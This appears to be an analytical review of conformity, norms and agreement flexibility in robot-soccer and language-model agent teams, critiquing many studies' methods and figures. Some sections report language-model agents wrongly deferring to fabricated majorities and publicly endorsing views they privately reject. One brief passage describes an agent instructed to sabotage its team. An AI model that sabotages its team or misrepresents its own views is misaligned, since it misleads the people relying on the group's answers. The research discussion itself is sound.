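Their team has four agents, who each make four yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes between 0 and 1 to performance, depending on its own answer and the answers to other choices. For example, when the answer to B is "yes", choice A might contribute 0.6 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". When the answer to B is "no", A might contribute 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no". The best answer to A therefore depends on B, and changing B can spoil a good answer to A. In the simple version of the task, each choice's contribution depends on two other choices by the same agent. In the complex version,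 it also depends on four choices by teammates.

Two of each agent's choices are private and the other two are social, meaning that everyone on the team faces the same question, such as which presentation software to use. In every round, an agent considers reversing one of its choices and does so if this raises its score:

score = *w*₁ × pay + *w*₂ × compliance

In the basic version, pay is the average contribution of the agent's own four choices. Compliance is how closely the agent's two social choices match those that two teammates have reported over the last 50 rounds. The weights on pay and compliance add up to 1, and the researchers set the weight on compliance to 0, 0.3 or 0.5.

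These weights have a stronger effect than they may seem to. Suppose every report that an agent remembers matches its current answer to one of the social questions. Reversing this answer would lower its compliance by 0.5, because it is one of two. With equal weights, the agent will therefore do so only if its pay rises by more than 0.5. The table gives the smallest gain in pay that justifies a change:

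| Remembered reports that match the agent's current answer | Weight of 0.3 on compliance | Weight of 0.5 on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | 0 |
| **75%** | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| **100%** | 0.21 | 0.50 |

An agent's payoff is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1, so a single change will rarely raise it by 0.5. Once the reports agree, an agent that gives compliance and payoff equal weight will therefore rarely depart from them, even if the shared answer is bad for it.

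Khodzhimatov and colleagues ran each version of their model 1,000 times for 500 rounds. Teams did worse when agents put more weight on compliance. The loss was larger in complex tasks and grew with the number of social choices. Reporting to more teammates made no significant difference, whereas the number of connections was crucial in Lazer and Friedman's and Zollman's models.

In these runs, what worked for one agent was only weakly correlated (0.3) with what worked for another. When the researchers raised the correlation to 0.9 or more, conformity could improve performance in the simple task, probably because a teammate's choice was then good evidence of what would work for the agent itself. Similarly, two wingers who face similar defenders might gain from copying each other, but a goalkeeper would learn little from either. In the complex task, raising the correlation made no significant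 difference.

Rewarding agents for the team's performance instead of their own usually did not make up for the performance lost to conformity. It helped in the long run when the task was complex and agents put the heaviest weight on compliance. When the task was simple and the weight on compliance was moderate, teams did better when rewards depended more on each agent's own performance.

The model is biased against conformity in that its agents gain nothing practical by making the same choice, whereas real colleagues who all use the same software can edit one another's slides. It shows how conformity can lower a team's performance, but leaves out the main reason for having conventions. It also provides little evidence about how norms affect conformity, because what Khodzhimatov and colleagues call a descriptive norm is a record of what others have done, and nobody objects if an agent departs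 from it. The simulation suggests that performance could fall if turning an agreement into a norm makes agents care more about compliance, but the researchers set the weight on compliance themselves.

### How can we measure a team's diversity?

Conformity may make the members of a team more alike, so researchers who study its effects need a measure of how alike they are. Lybäck uses social entropy, which the roboticist Tucker Balch adapted from information theory. It requires dividing the team into classes of agents that behave alike. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents in class *i*, the entropy in bits is

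*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

In Lybäck's example, a group has one agent of one type and three of another, so the shares are 0.25 and 0.75:

*H* = −(0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75) = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811

The table compares this with other ways of dividing four agents:

| Agents in each class | Social entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| **4** | 0 |
| **3, 1** | 0.811 |
| **2, 2** | 1 |
| **2, 1, 1** | 1.5 |
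| **1, 1, 1, 1** | 2 |

The measure depends only on the sizes of the classes. A team of one goalkeeper and three forwards has the same entropy as a team of one forward and three goalkeepers, though the second team would score fewer goals. The measure also ignores how different the classes are, so two players in different classes count as equally different whether their positions are a metre apart or at opposite ends of the pitch.

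Balch's hierarchic social entropy addresses the second problem. It first groups only identical agents into the same class, then gradually loosens the standard until the whole team is one class, and adds up the entropy along the way. For a team of two, the total is the distance between the two agents. Lybäck describes this version but used the simpler one in his experiment.

### Lybäck's soccer experiment

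Lybäck took a program for simulated robot soccer and made five teams that differed in two settings. One was the home position of each player, and the other was how strongly the player tended to attack. Each team played three games against the same control team, whose eleven players all had different home positions and whose tendency to attack rose from 30% in defenders to 90% in forwards. The table shows the results:

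| Team | Home positions | Positioning entropy | Tendency to attack | Goal difference over three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kids0** | 2 | 0.44 | 80% | −15 |
| **Agr** | 3 | 1.19 | 99% | −9 |
| **Kids2** | 3 | 1.35 | 50% for defenders, 90% for forwards | −7 |
| **Kids3** | 11 | 3.46 | 80% | −1 |
| **Kids1** | 11 | 3.46 | 50% | −8 |

Lybäck concludes that teams with more varied positions did better. The best evidence is that Kids0, which gave all ten outfield players the same home position, did 14 goals worse than Kids3, which had varied positions but the same tendency to attack. But Kids3 and Kids1 had equally varied positions and still differed by seven goals, apparently because they differed in their tendency to attack. The other two teams differed from these in both settings, so we can't tell how much of their results was due to positions.

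Each team also played only three games, so a couple of lucky goals could have changed the ranking of Agr, Kids1 and Kids2. Lybäck left Kids1 out of his graph of entropy against performance because he considered it badly designed, which makes the relationship look much stronger than it was. The correlation between entropy and goal difference is about 0.95 without Kids1 but about 0.76 across all five teams, and with so few teams, 0.76 could easily be due to chance.

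Another problem is that the thesis lists twelve players for Agr (a goalkeeper, three defenders and eight forwards) and calculates the team's entropy from all twelve. The entropy would be 1.24 instead of 1.19 with one fewer forward, or 1.10 with one fewer defender. Either correction would make little difference to the overall pattern, but the error casts some doubt on the other figures.

Even a flawless version of the experiment would not have tested whether conformity is harmful, because Lybäck chose the home positions himself. The players in Kids0 followed a worse plan than those in Kids3, but they were no more obedient. The experiment does suggest that a soccer team needs its players in different places.

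### Which tasks reward diversity?

Balch's doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Diversity in Learning Robot Teams* (1998), found that more diverse teams did better in simulated soccer but worse in foraging, where robots search for objects and bring them back. A plausible explanation is that a single robot can forage well by itself, so once one has found a good method, the rest can use it too. But a soccer player can't defend and attack at the same time, so the team gains if the players divide these jobs.

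The robots in this result learned their own behaviour, and Balch influenced how diverse they became by changing how he rewarded them. Robots rewarded for their own achievements tended to become alike, while those that all received the same reward for the team's success tended to specialise. The type of reward also affected how well they learned. As Lybäck notes, a robot that shares in the team's reward may get credit for a success it had nothing to do with, and draw the wrong lesson. Poor learning, rather than diversity, may therefore explain why some of the diverse foragers did badly.

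Balch's results still help explain when conformity is risky. Agents could use one another's solutions in his foraging task and in the simplest version of Khodzhimatov and colleagues' model with highly correlated tasks. In soccer and in the more complex model, a choice that is right for one agent may be wrong for another because of what the rest of the team is doing.

### Do language models follow the majority?

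In August 2026, news sites reported that AI agents tend to follow the majority even when nobody asks them to (e.g. Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The study behind these reports had just appeared in *Science Advances*, but it was based on older models. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had first released it in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

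They gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. The program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and earned nothing by agreeing. For nearly all of the ten models, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose the first option:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Here *m* is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The "majority force" β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the agents favour the first option, *m* is 0.2, and the chance that the next agent chooses it depends on β as follows:

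| Majority force (β) | Chance of choosing the option that 60% favour |
|---|---|
| **0** | 50% |
| **0.5** | 55% |
| **1** | 60% |
| **2** | 69% |
| **3.75** | 82% |

Small majorities tend to fade when β, the majority force, is below 1, because agents join them less often than their size would suggest, and tend to grow when β is above 1. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as groups became large. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a high β at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested.

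We can't tell from these numbers whether conformity makes a group less accurate, because neither option was right and the agents had no information of their own to ignore. Following the majority is a sensible way for a team to agree on an arbitrary signal. De Marzo told Öz that the study had found one basic ingredient of teamwork, which does not prove that agents could collaborate on anything complicated.

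### What happens when the majority is wrong?

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) connects this study with two follow-ups on the harm that conformity can do. One of them, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The researchers showed models an image with an easy question, such as which of two colours matched a third. The models were almost always right on their own. The researchers then showed them up to ten wrong answers, which they attributed to other participants.

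In similar experiments with people, the error rate rises to about 30 or 40% after they hear three or four wrong answers, then levels off. For most of the models it kept rising, and some gave the wrong answer almost every time. The models conformed more on harder questions, and being confident in the right answer did not reliably stop them from conforming.

The main model that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed less when the other participants disagreed with one another. It conformed much less when a fifth of their listed answers were correct, and the effect almost disappeared when half were. A single teammate who speaks up may therefore help a team a lot, which is a reason to be careful about norms that punish dissent.

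The experiment shows how easily a group can mislead a model, but not how often this would happen in practice. If the other agents were independent and each was right 95% of the time, the first three would all be wrong only about once in 8,000 cases. An agent that saw all three agree on a different answer would have good reason to doubt its own. In the experiment, all three were wrong because the researchers had written their answers. The danger is greater in a team whose members run the same model or have already copied one another, because their agreement is much weaker evidence.

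Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others because they think the others may know better, from normative conformity, in which they do so to fit in. Most of Bellina and colleagues' models conformed more when their answers would be public, which suggests that some of their conformity was normative. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) also found evidence of normative conformity, though its extent varied greatly between models. The same paper cites research on people in which informational conformity improved employees' innovation and normative conformity harmed it, although normative conformity may promote cooperation. The distinction matters to Lybäck's conjecture because a norm gives agents a reason to conform regardless of whether the others are right.

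### Can a group get stuck with a view its members don't favour?

The other follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, examined choices on which models have a preference. It covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, and added a term *h* to the formula for a model's bias:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

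A large group can remain on the side its members would not otherwise choose if the majority force is strong enough compared with the bias. When β is 2, this can happen if the bias has less influence than a majority of about 63 to 37. When β is 3, the limit rises to a majority of about 72 to 28. When β is 1 or less, the group always returns to the side it favours.

In one example, groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between two views on gender. Groups that started evenly split always settled on the same view, but when 90% of the agents started with the other view, virtually every group stayed with it. On energy, groups running the same model always came to prefer renewables to fossil fuels, however few agents favoured them at the start. Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

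The researchers call this collective misalignment, meaning that a group has settled on a different view from the one it would reach after an even start. Either view might be wrong. But the result shows how a team could keep a tactic that none of its members would now choose. Even if every player saw that the opponents had changed their formation, each might stick to the old plan because the other ten were doing so.

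Agents may also be unaware of how many others share their doubts. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a position, but many went along with it in conversation. When asked privately afterwards, they underestimated the share of opponents by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The experimenters had told agents that the others seemed supportive and had given them the goal of fitting in. Leaving out the claim about the others lowered conformity by only about 3 points, and leaving out the goal lowered it by 14. Agents still conformed when both were missing.

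### When does discussion make a group more accurate?

Language models do not always adopt one another's errors. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Some communities answered competition mathematics problems that each had two possible answers. Each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, so their knowledge differed. The agents first answered alone, then repeatedly sent their neighbours an answer with one reason for it.

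Communication improved accuracy on average. With all four models in the main experiment, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than from a right one to a wrong one. The first majority was effectively a vote taken before the agents influenced one another, so these groups usually did better by talking than they would have by voting immediately.

To find out why, El and colleagues estimated how much influence each neighbour had. Agents knew some neighbours as friendly and others as unfriendly. A friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11 to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer, depending on the model. This advantage is modest, since for GPT-4o-mini ten friendly neighbours who were right had about as much influence as eleven who were wrong. Discussion of this kind can help a divided group, but it will less often correct an agent surrounded by others who are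 wrong, as agents were in Bellina and colleagues' experiment.

The messages probably helped because they contained reasons an agent could check, such as an argument about a hyperbola, rather than just answers. But the agents also had eight more chances to think about the problem, and language models often do better with more computation. A fair test would compare these groups with agents that exchanged only answers and with agents that reconsidered alone.

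Three of the four models in the main experiment date from 2024 or 2025. El and colleagues also tested communities of 64 agents that combined GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could predict how the agents' opinions would change about as well as before. This suggests that newer models influence one another about as predictably, but it does not show whether they gain as much from discussion.

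The benefit also depends on the question having a correct answer that agents can recognise. When El and colleagues gave the agents political statements instead of mathematics problems, the agents' opinions again became firmer as they talked. With three of the four models, those opinions also drifted to the political right.

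## How can a team keep an agreement loose and still coordinate?

A team could guard against conformity by making fewer agreements, but its players would then get in each other's way more often. It could instead agree only on what the players need to predict about one another and leave the rest to each player's judgement. Robot soccer teams had to do this in the 1990s because their players could barely communicate during a match.

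### The locker-room agreement

Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, describe a team for a simulator in which all 22 players shared one unreliable channel. A player could hear at most one message every 0.2 seconds. If all the others had talked as fast as they could, it would have heard one message in 42. But teammates could communicate freely before the match and at half-time, and Stone and Veloso used these periods to give every player an identical copy of a locker-room agreement.

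The agreement gives each position a home range and a larger maximum range. A player may stand anywhere in its home range, and it no longer holds the position if it leaves the maximum range. Player 7 can therefore drop back without asking anyone when the ball is on the far side of the field. Players can also change positions. The agreement ranks the positions within each part of the team, and a player normally moves only to a higher-ranked one.

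A formation is a complete set of positions. The team starts in a 4-4-2, with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards, and the agreement specifies when to change:

- If the team is behind by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, it switches to an attacking 3-3-4.
- If it is ahead by at least that many, it switches to a defensive 8-2-0.
- Otherwise, it plays 4-4-2.

For example, a team that is two goals down starts to attack with two minutes left. Every player can follow the score and the clock, so they can all switch at the same moment without sending a message.

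The agreement includes set-plays for recurring situations such as corner kicks. When the referee announces a corner, the players begin a set-play with five roles, each with a place to stand and something to do with the ball. Each player works out independently who should take which role by finding the assignment that minimizes the total distance the five players move from their usual positions. A player returns to its usual position once it has kicked the ball or a set time has passed.

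Players can still disagree about the current formation, for example because one of them missed a cue. Every message therefore includes the formation the sender believes the team is using and the time it took effect. Suppose player 7 believes the team switched to 3-3-4 in the eighth minute, but player 8 reports that the team has played 4-4-2 since the start. Player 7 keeps the more recent formation and tells player 8 about it. If the two times are equal, a ranking of roles determines which formation they use.

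Stone and Veloso tested this by letting one player change the formation and announce the change only once. The whole team took an average of 1.3 seconds to switch when a midfielder made the change. The average rose to 3.4 seconds when the change came from the goalkeeper, whose message reached fewer than half of its teammates directly, and the slowest of the 50 changes left some players following an outdated plan for 23.8 seconds.

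### How much did flexibility help?

To test the other parts, Stone and Veloso played three versions of the team against one with rigid positions and no set-plays. The players were otherwise identical, and each version played 38 ten-minute games:

| Version | Won | Lost | Drawn | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible positions and set-plays** | 34 | 1 | 3 | 223–82 |
| **Flexible positions only** | 26 | 6 | 6 | 157–87 |
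| **Set-plays only** | 28 | 5 | 5 | 187–108 |

These differences are much too large to be luck. The rigid team was also not especially weak. Stone and Veloso entered a similar team in the 1997 RoboCup, where it won its first four games by a combined 49–4 and then lost 6–0 to their flexible team.

Making an agreement stricter can also help a team. Set-plays specify where five players should stand and what each should do, and they improved the team about as much as flexible positions did. The team benefited from more discretion in open play but less at a corner, where the players know what is about to happen and have time to get into place.

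Even the flexible positions gave players less freedom than the name suggests. For instance, when the ball is on a player's side of the field, the player tries to stand on the line between the ball and its own goal. This rule is more detailed than "stand here", and any teammate who can see the ball can predict roughly where the player will be.

The 38-game tests did not cover the rule for switching formations, because both teams played 4-4-2 throughout. In a separate comparison, Stone and Veloso matched six fixed formations against one another. Games involving the 8-2-0 averaged 2.1 goals, compared with 4.8 for the 3-3-4, so the 8-2-0 seems suitable for protecting a lead. But this comparison did not test whether switching mid-game helps.

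The team lost its 1997 semi-final 6–0 to the eventual champion, and Stone and Veloso think the score might have been closer if it had not switched to attack near the end. Under their rule, a team switches earlier the further behind it is. A team five goals down attacks for half the match, so the more outmatched a team is, the longer it leaves its defence exposed. A human captain might have noticed this and kept the defenders back, but these players had no authority to overrule the agreement.

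### Was the agreement a norm?

The locker-room agreement never changed during a match, but it left some actions open and specified in advance when others should change. Only the designers could rewrite it, as they did before the semi-final to make the team start more defensively.

Stone and Veloso borrow terms from work on norms, calling the making of the agreement "norm acceptance" and its use "norm compliance". But their players complied because the agreement was part of their program. No player could decide to disobey, and none could reprimand another. This is closer to what Noriega and colleagues call regimentation than to what they call regulation. We therefore can't learn from these games whether a team loses flexibility when its members begin to enforce an agreement.

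Lybäck advises keeping some agreements loose, but an agreement can be loose because it permits a lot or because nobody enforces it strictly. The agreements in Stone and Veloso's team permitted a lot, and the players always obeyed them. A norm could also permit a lot and be strictly enforced. If the team's norm were "the left winger stays in its range", the goalkeeper could object every time the winger left that range but would have no say over where the winger stood within it.

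Such a norm would probably be lost if agents learned it by observation. A substitute that watched player 7 for a few matches would see where it usually stood and might conclude that the rule required that exact spot. A team that wants its norms to permit a range of behaviour therefore has to state the range.

Players who can choose where to stand are also harder to find. Stone and Veloso's players could ask a teammate where it was before passing, but this used up scarce time on the channel. When one player asked the whole team and everybody answered at once, only one answer got through. The agreement therefore made the players answer in turn, in an order based on their numbers, and an average of 8.1 answers out of ten arrived. This strict rule about when to speak helped make it possible to leave the players' positions loose.

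### When may an agent drop a commitment?

The locker-room agreement deals with changes that its designers could foresee. Agents also need a policy for what to do when something unexpected makes a commitment pointless. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, argues that commitments should be fairly stable but not irrevocable, and that agents need rules for when to reconsider them and whom to tell. (Jennings calls these rules conventions, which is a different use of the word from Lewis's.)

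Whom to tell depends on who is relying on the commitment. Suppose player 7 has promised to cross the ball and player 9 is running to meet it. Player 9 has a strong dependency, because its run is useless without the cross. Player 8 is moving forward in case the ball runs loose. Its dependency is weak, because it would benefit from the cross but can do something useful without it. One of Jennings's sample policies, for teams that can't send many messages, works as follows:

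1. Drop the commitment if you have fulfilled it, if it has become impossible, or if the reason for it no longer applies.
2. If you have fulfilled it, tell every agent with a related commitment.
3. If you dropped it for one of the other reasons, tell the agents that strongly depend on it.
4. Tell those that weakly depend on it only if the channel has room.

If a defender blocks player 7's path, player 7 must therefore warn player 9 but may leave player 8 to find out for itself.

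Jennings requires agents that make a joint commitment as a team to tell all the other members when their commitment changes. Under a more detailed policy, agents whose plan fails first look for a new plan with the same team, then for one with a different team, and give up the goal only if both attempts fail.

Agents can also avoid some of this trouble by promising less. Jennings recommends that they describe their commitments in enough detail for others to coordinate with them, but no more. Player 9 needs to know that the ball will come to the far post, but not whether player 7 will dribble first. If player 7 never promised to dribble, it can change its mind without telling anyone.

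These policies take time and messages. An agent that keeps checking its commitments has less time to act on them. Jennings reports that in experiments by Kinny and Georgeff (1991), "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did better than agents that sometimes reconsidered, and the most cautious agents did worst. But more elaborate policies become more valuable when the environment changes quickly. In a planning system by Durfee that Jennings describes, agents told each other only about significant changes of plan, because reporting every small one could have set off a chain reaction of further changes. As a result, agents sometimes had to act on slightly outdated information.

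Jennings's policy also relies on agents to be honest about their reasons. A self-interested winger could announce that a cross had become impossible whenever it preferred to shoot. A decommitment penalty discourages this without requiring anyone to check the excuse. *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents* (Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings, 2001) combines the two approaches. Its agents choose how firmly to commit (totally, partially or loosely) and what penalty applies if they withdraw, and they can revise both as circumstances change.

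### Expiry dates and limited contexts

An agreement with an expiry date ends without anyone having to decide or announce it. The set-plays work this way, since each player leaves its role after a fixed time even if the ball never arrives. An expiry date could also stop a temporary arrangement from becoming a norm by accident, as happens when a new teammate mistakes a one-match deal for a team rule, but only if the new teammate knows about the date.

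The parties also need synchronized clocks. Stone and Veloso's players ignored any message more than a second old, so that opponents could not confuse them by repeating earlier messages. In a test, opponents sent 73 such messages, and every player that heard one ignored it. The players also ignored one genuine message, because the sender's clock was wrong by more than a second. If two parties' clocks differ, one may stop keeping an agreement while the other still relies on it.

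Agents have to renegotiate short agreements more often, which matters if arranging them takes a lot of work. Agents are also more tempted to break an agreement when they know it will end soon, as in the catering contracts.

A team can also loosen an agreement by limiting where it applies. In Vouros's simulation, for example, pairs of workers and bosses could settle on separate meeting times. If such an agreement is bad, it does little damage, and the parties can change it without consulting the whole society.

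However, limited agreements are easier to misunderstand, because the parties may describe the world differently. In Vouros's example, a team member divides the day into periods P1 and P2, while the coordinator calls them X2 and X1. If they wrongly agree that P1 is X1, both will think they have a deal but turn up at different times. Agents also have to recognise when a limited rule applies. The referee announces a corner to everybody, but with a rule for "when we are under pressure", each player would have to judge for itself, and some would follow the rule while others did not.

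### Different norms for different groups

A large population can also let its subgroups follow different norms. Griffiths and Luck (2010) argue in *Norm Diversity and Emergence in Tag-Based Cooperation* that if one norm collapses, the agents that followed it can adopt another that is already working instead of building a new one.

In the simulation, each of 100 agents has a tolerance and a visible tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. An agent helps a neighbour if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the agent's score by 0.1 and raises the neighbour's by 1. Agents copy the tags and tolerances of agents with higher scores, so groups with similar tags form. But 30% of the agents are cheats, which accept help and never give any.

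Griffiths and Luck tested two defences against the cheats. The first, context assessment, makes agents more generous when their neighbours are generous. An agent sets its new limit halfway between its tolerance and the average rate at which its neighbours have helped. With a tolerance of 0.1 and neighbours who help half the time, it will help any agent whose tag is within 0.3 of its own. The second defence, rewiring, lets each agent periodically replace the less helpful half of its neighbours with others that its best neighbours recommend.

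The table shows how often agents helped and how many different tags remained at the end. In the changing population, agents were ten times as likely to receive a new random tag.

| Defence | Stable: help given | Stable: tags | Changing: help given | Changing: tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20.4% | 35.8 | 3.2% | 79.2 |
| **Context assessment** | 47.5% | 3.7 | 42.9% | 12.1 |
| **Rewiring** | 57.0% | 11.9 | 49.8% | 16.8 |
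| **Both** | 68.6% | 4.4 | 63.1% | 10.4 |

If cheats make up 30% of the population throughout, the rate of help can't exceed about 70%, so the two defences together nearly reached that limit in the stable population.

Rewiring is the most interesting defence for a designer who wants diversity. In the stable population, it produced more cooperation than context assessment, even though its groups were much smaller (8.4 agents per tag, compared with 27). A norm therefore doesn't need to be widespread to support cooperation. Combining the defences produced the most help, but it left few alternatives in the stable population, and in one run a single group dominated throughout.

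Griffiths and Luck treat each tag as a norm, but no agent in their model objects to another's choice of tag, so a tag is more like a membership badge. They also did not destroy a norm to test whether populations with more alternatives recovered faster, so their main argument for diversity is untested.

Both defences require agents to keep records of how their neighbours behave. Rewiring also depends on honest recommendations, and in the model, agents can't fake their tags. In a real network, a cheat might recommend other cheats or copy the tag of a generous group. A soccer team's subgroups also have to work together. The defenders and the forwards could have different norms about when to hold their positions, but a midfielder would have to know both.

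### Fixed and adjustable roles among language models

Designers of language-model teams face a similar choice between fixed and flexible roles. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, roles fixed in advance are simple and work well in structured settings, but may be too rigid when the task changes. Some recent experiments compare the two.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested several ways of dividing work on invented business tasks, such as planning a change of security system. In one, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked at the same time. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order. Each one saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided not to take part. In a third, all the agents chose their roles at once, with only a record of earlier tasks to guide them. Another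 language model scored the results from 0.25 to 1:

| Team | Coordinator assigns roles | Fixed order, own choice of role | All choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 × GPT-4.1-mini** | 0.640 | 0.724 | 0.503 |
| **16 × Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.767 | 0.875 | – |
| **16 × DeepSeek v3.2** | 0.738 | 0.829 | – |
| **16 × GLM-5** | 0.713 | 0.800 | – |

Agents did worst with complete freedom, because they duplicated roles when they could not see one another's choices. They did best with one strict rule about order and a free choice of role, an arrangement similar to the way Stone and Veloso's players took turns to speak.

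Dochkina concludes that designers should stop assigning roles in advance, but the experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. The agents that chose their own roles could also see their predecessors' finished work, while those with assigned roles worked in parallel. A fairer test would also give assigned roles to agents working in a fixed order. In a more direct comparison, with eight agents, free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score slightly, from 0.574 to 0.594, and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers from this that only strong models benefit from free roles, but GLM-5 did well with them when it worked in a fixed order, so what an agent can see of the others' work may matter more than whether it chooses its role.

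Working in order is also slow. Each agent has to wait for all those before it, so the time needed grows with the size of the team.

Changing roles helps only if the new roles suit the agents better. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that giving different models random roles in a debate sometimes worked better than using one model for every role and sometimes worse. The paper recommends matching roles to each model's abilities and to the problem.

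Even when a team knows who is best at a task, it may not let that agent lead. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four language models in a team without roles, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. Telling the teams who the expert was did not solve the problem, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and the other members'. Larger teams did worse.

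The same habit protected the teams against sabotage. When the researchers told one member to make the team fail, performance hardly dropped. Pappu and colleagues did not test teams with assigned roles, so we don't know whether appointing the expert as leader would have worked better. A team with an appointed leader would presumably be more vulnerable if the leader were the saboteur.

### Rules that agents can amend

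A team can also keep its rules binding but let its members change them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared this with fixed rules in groups of six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some groups started with no rules and voted on their own every ten turns. Others had to follow rules that an automated search had already found to work well. A third set had no rules.

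In one game, each player received ten tokens per round and decided how many to put in a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally. With six players, each token a player put in therefore earned the group 1.5 but returned only 0.25 to that player. The search produced rules that told agents to contribute all ten tokens and to punish anyone who contributed less. The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing these rules. At 0.75, every token in the pot loses a quarter of its value, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The table gives each group's score for productivity, survival and lack of conflict, with a maximum of about 0.6:

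| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents could amend | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| **0.75** | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the researchers measured productivity against what full contributors would earn at each multiplier. The fixed rules were best in the conditions they were designed for and worst when contributing became wasteful. The amendable rules were better than no rules in every row. Fixed rules were also best in a game about gathering resources for a building project, but neither kind of rule made a significant difference in a trading game.

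The voting groups did worse at the original multiplier partly because they were reluctant to enforce anything. In 30 runs across the three games, no agent proposed that players pay to punish free-riders. The agents preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. Even when they proposed a 5% penalty for low contributions, they gave no one the job of enforcing it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents amend rules, because the fixed rules also came from a better source. The search tested many candidates in full simulations, while the agents could vote only four times in this game and couldn't debate. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search and letting agents amend them. That would be a fairer test and a promising design.

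Stone and Veloso's approach suggests an alternative that needs no voting. The rule could have been "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, and nothing if it is below". This would be as strict as the original rule and would not have failed when the multiplier was 0.75. But whoever wrote it would have had to foresee that the multiplier might change. If nobody foresees the change, only agents that can amend their rules can correct the mistake.
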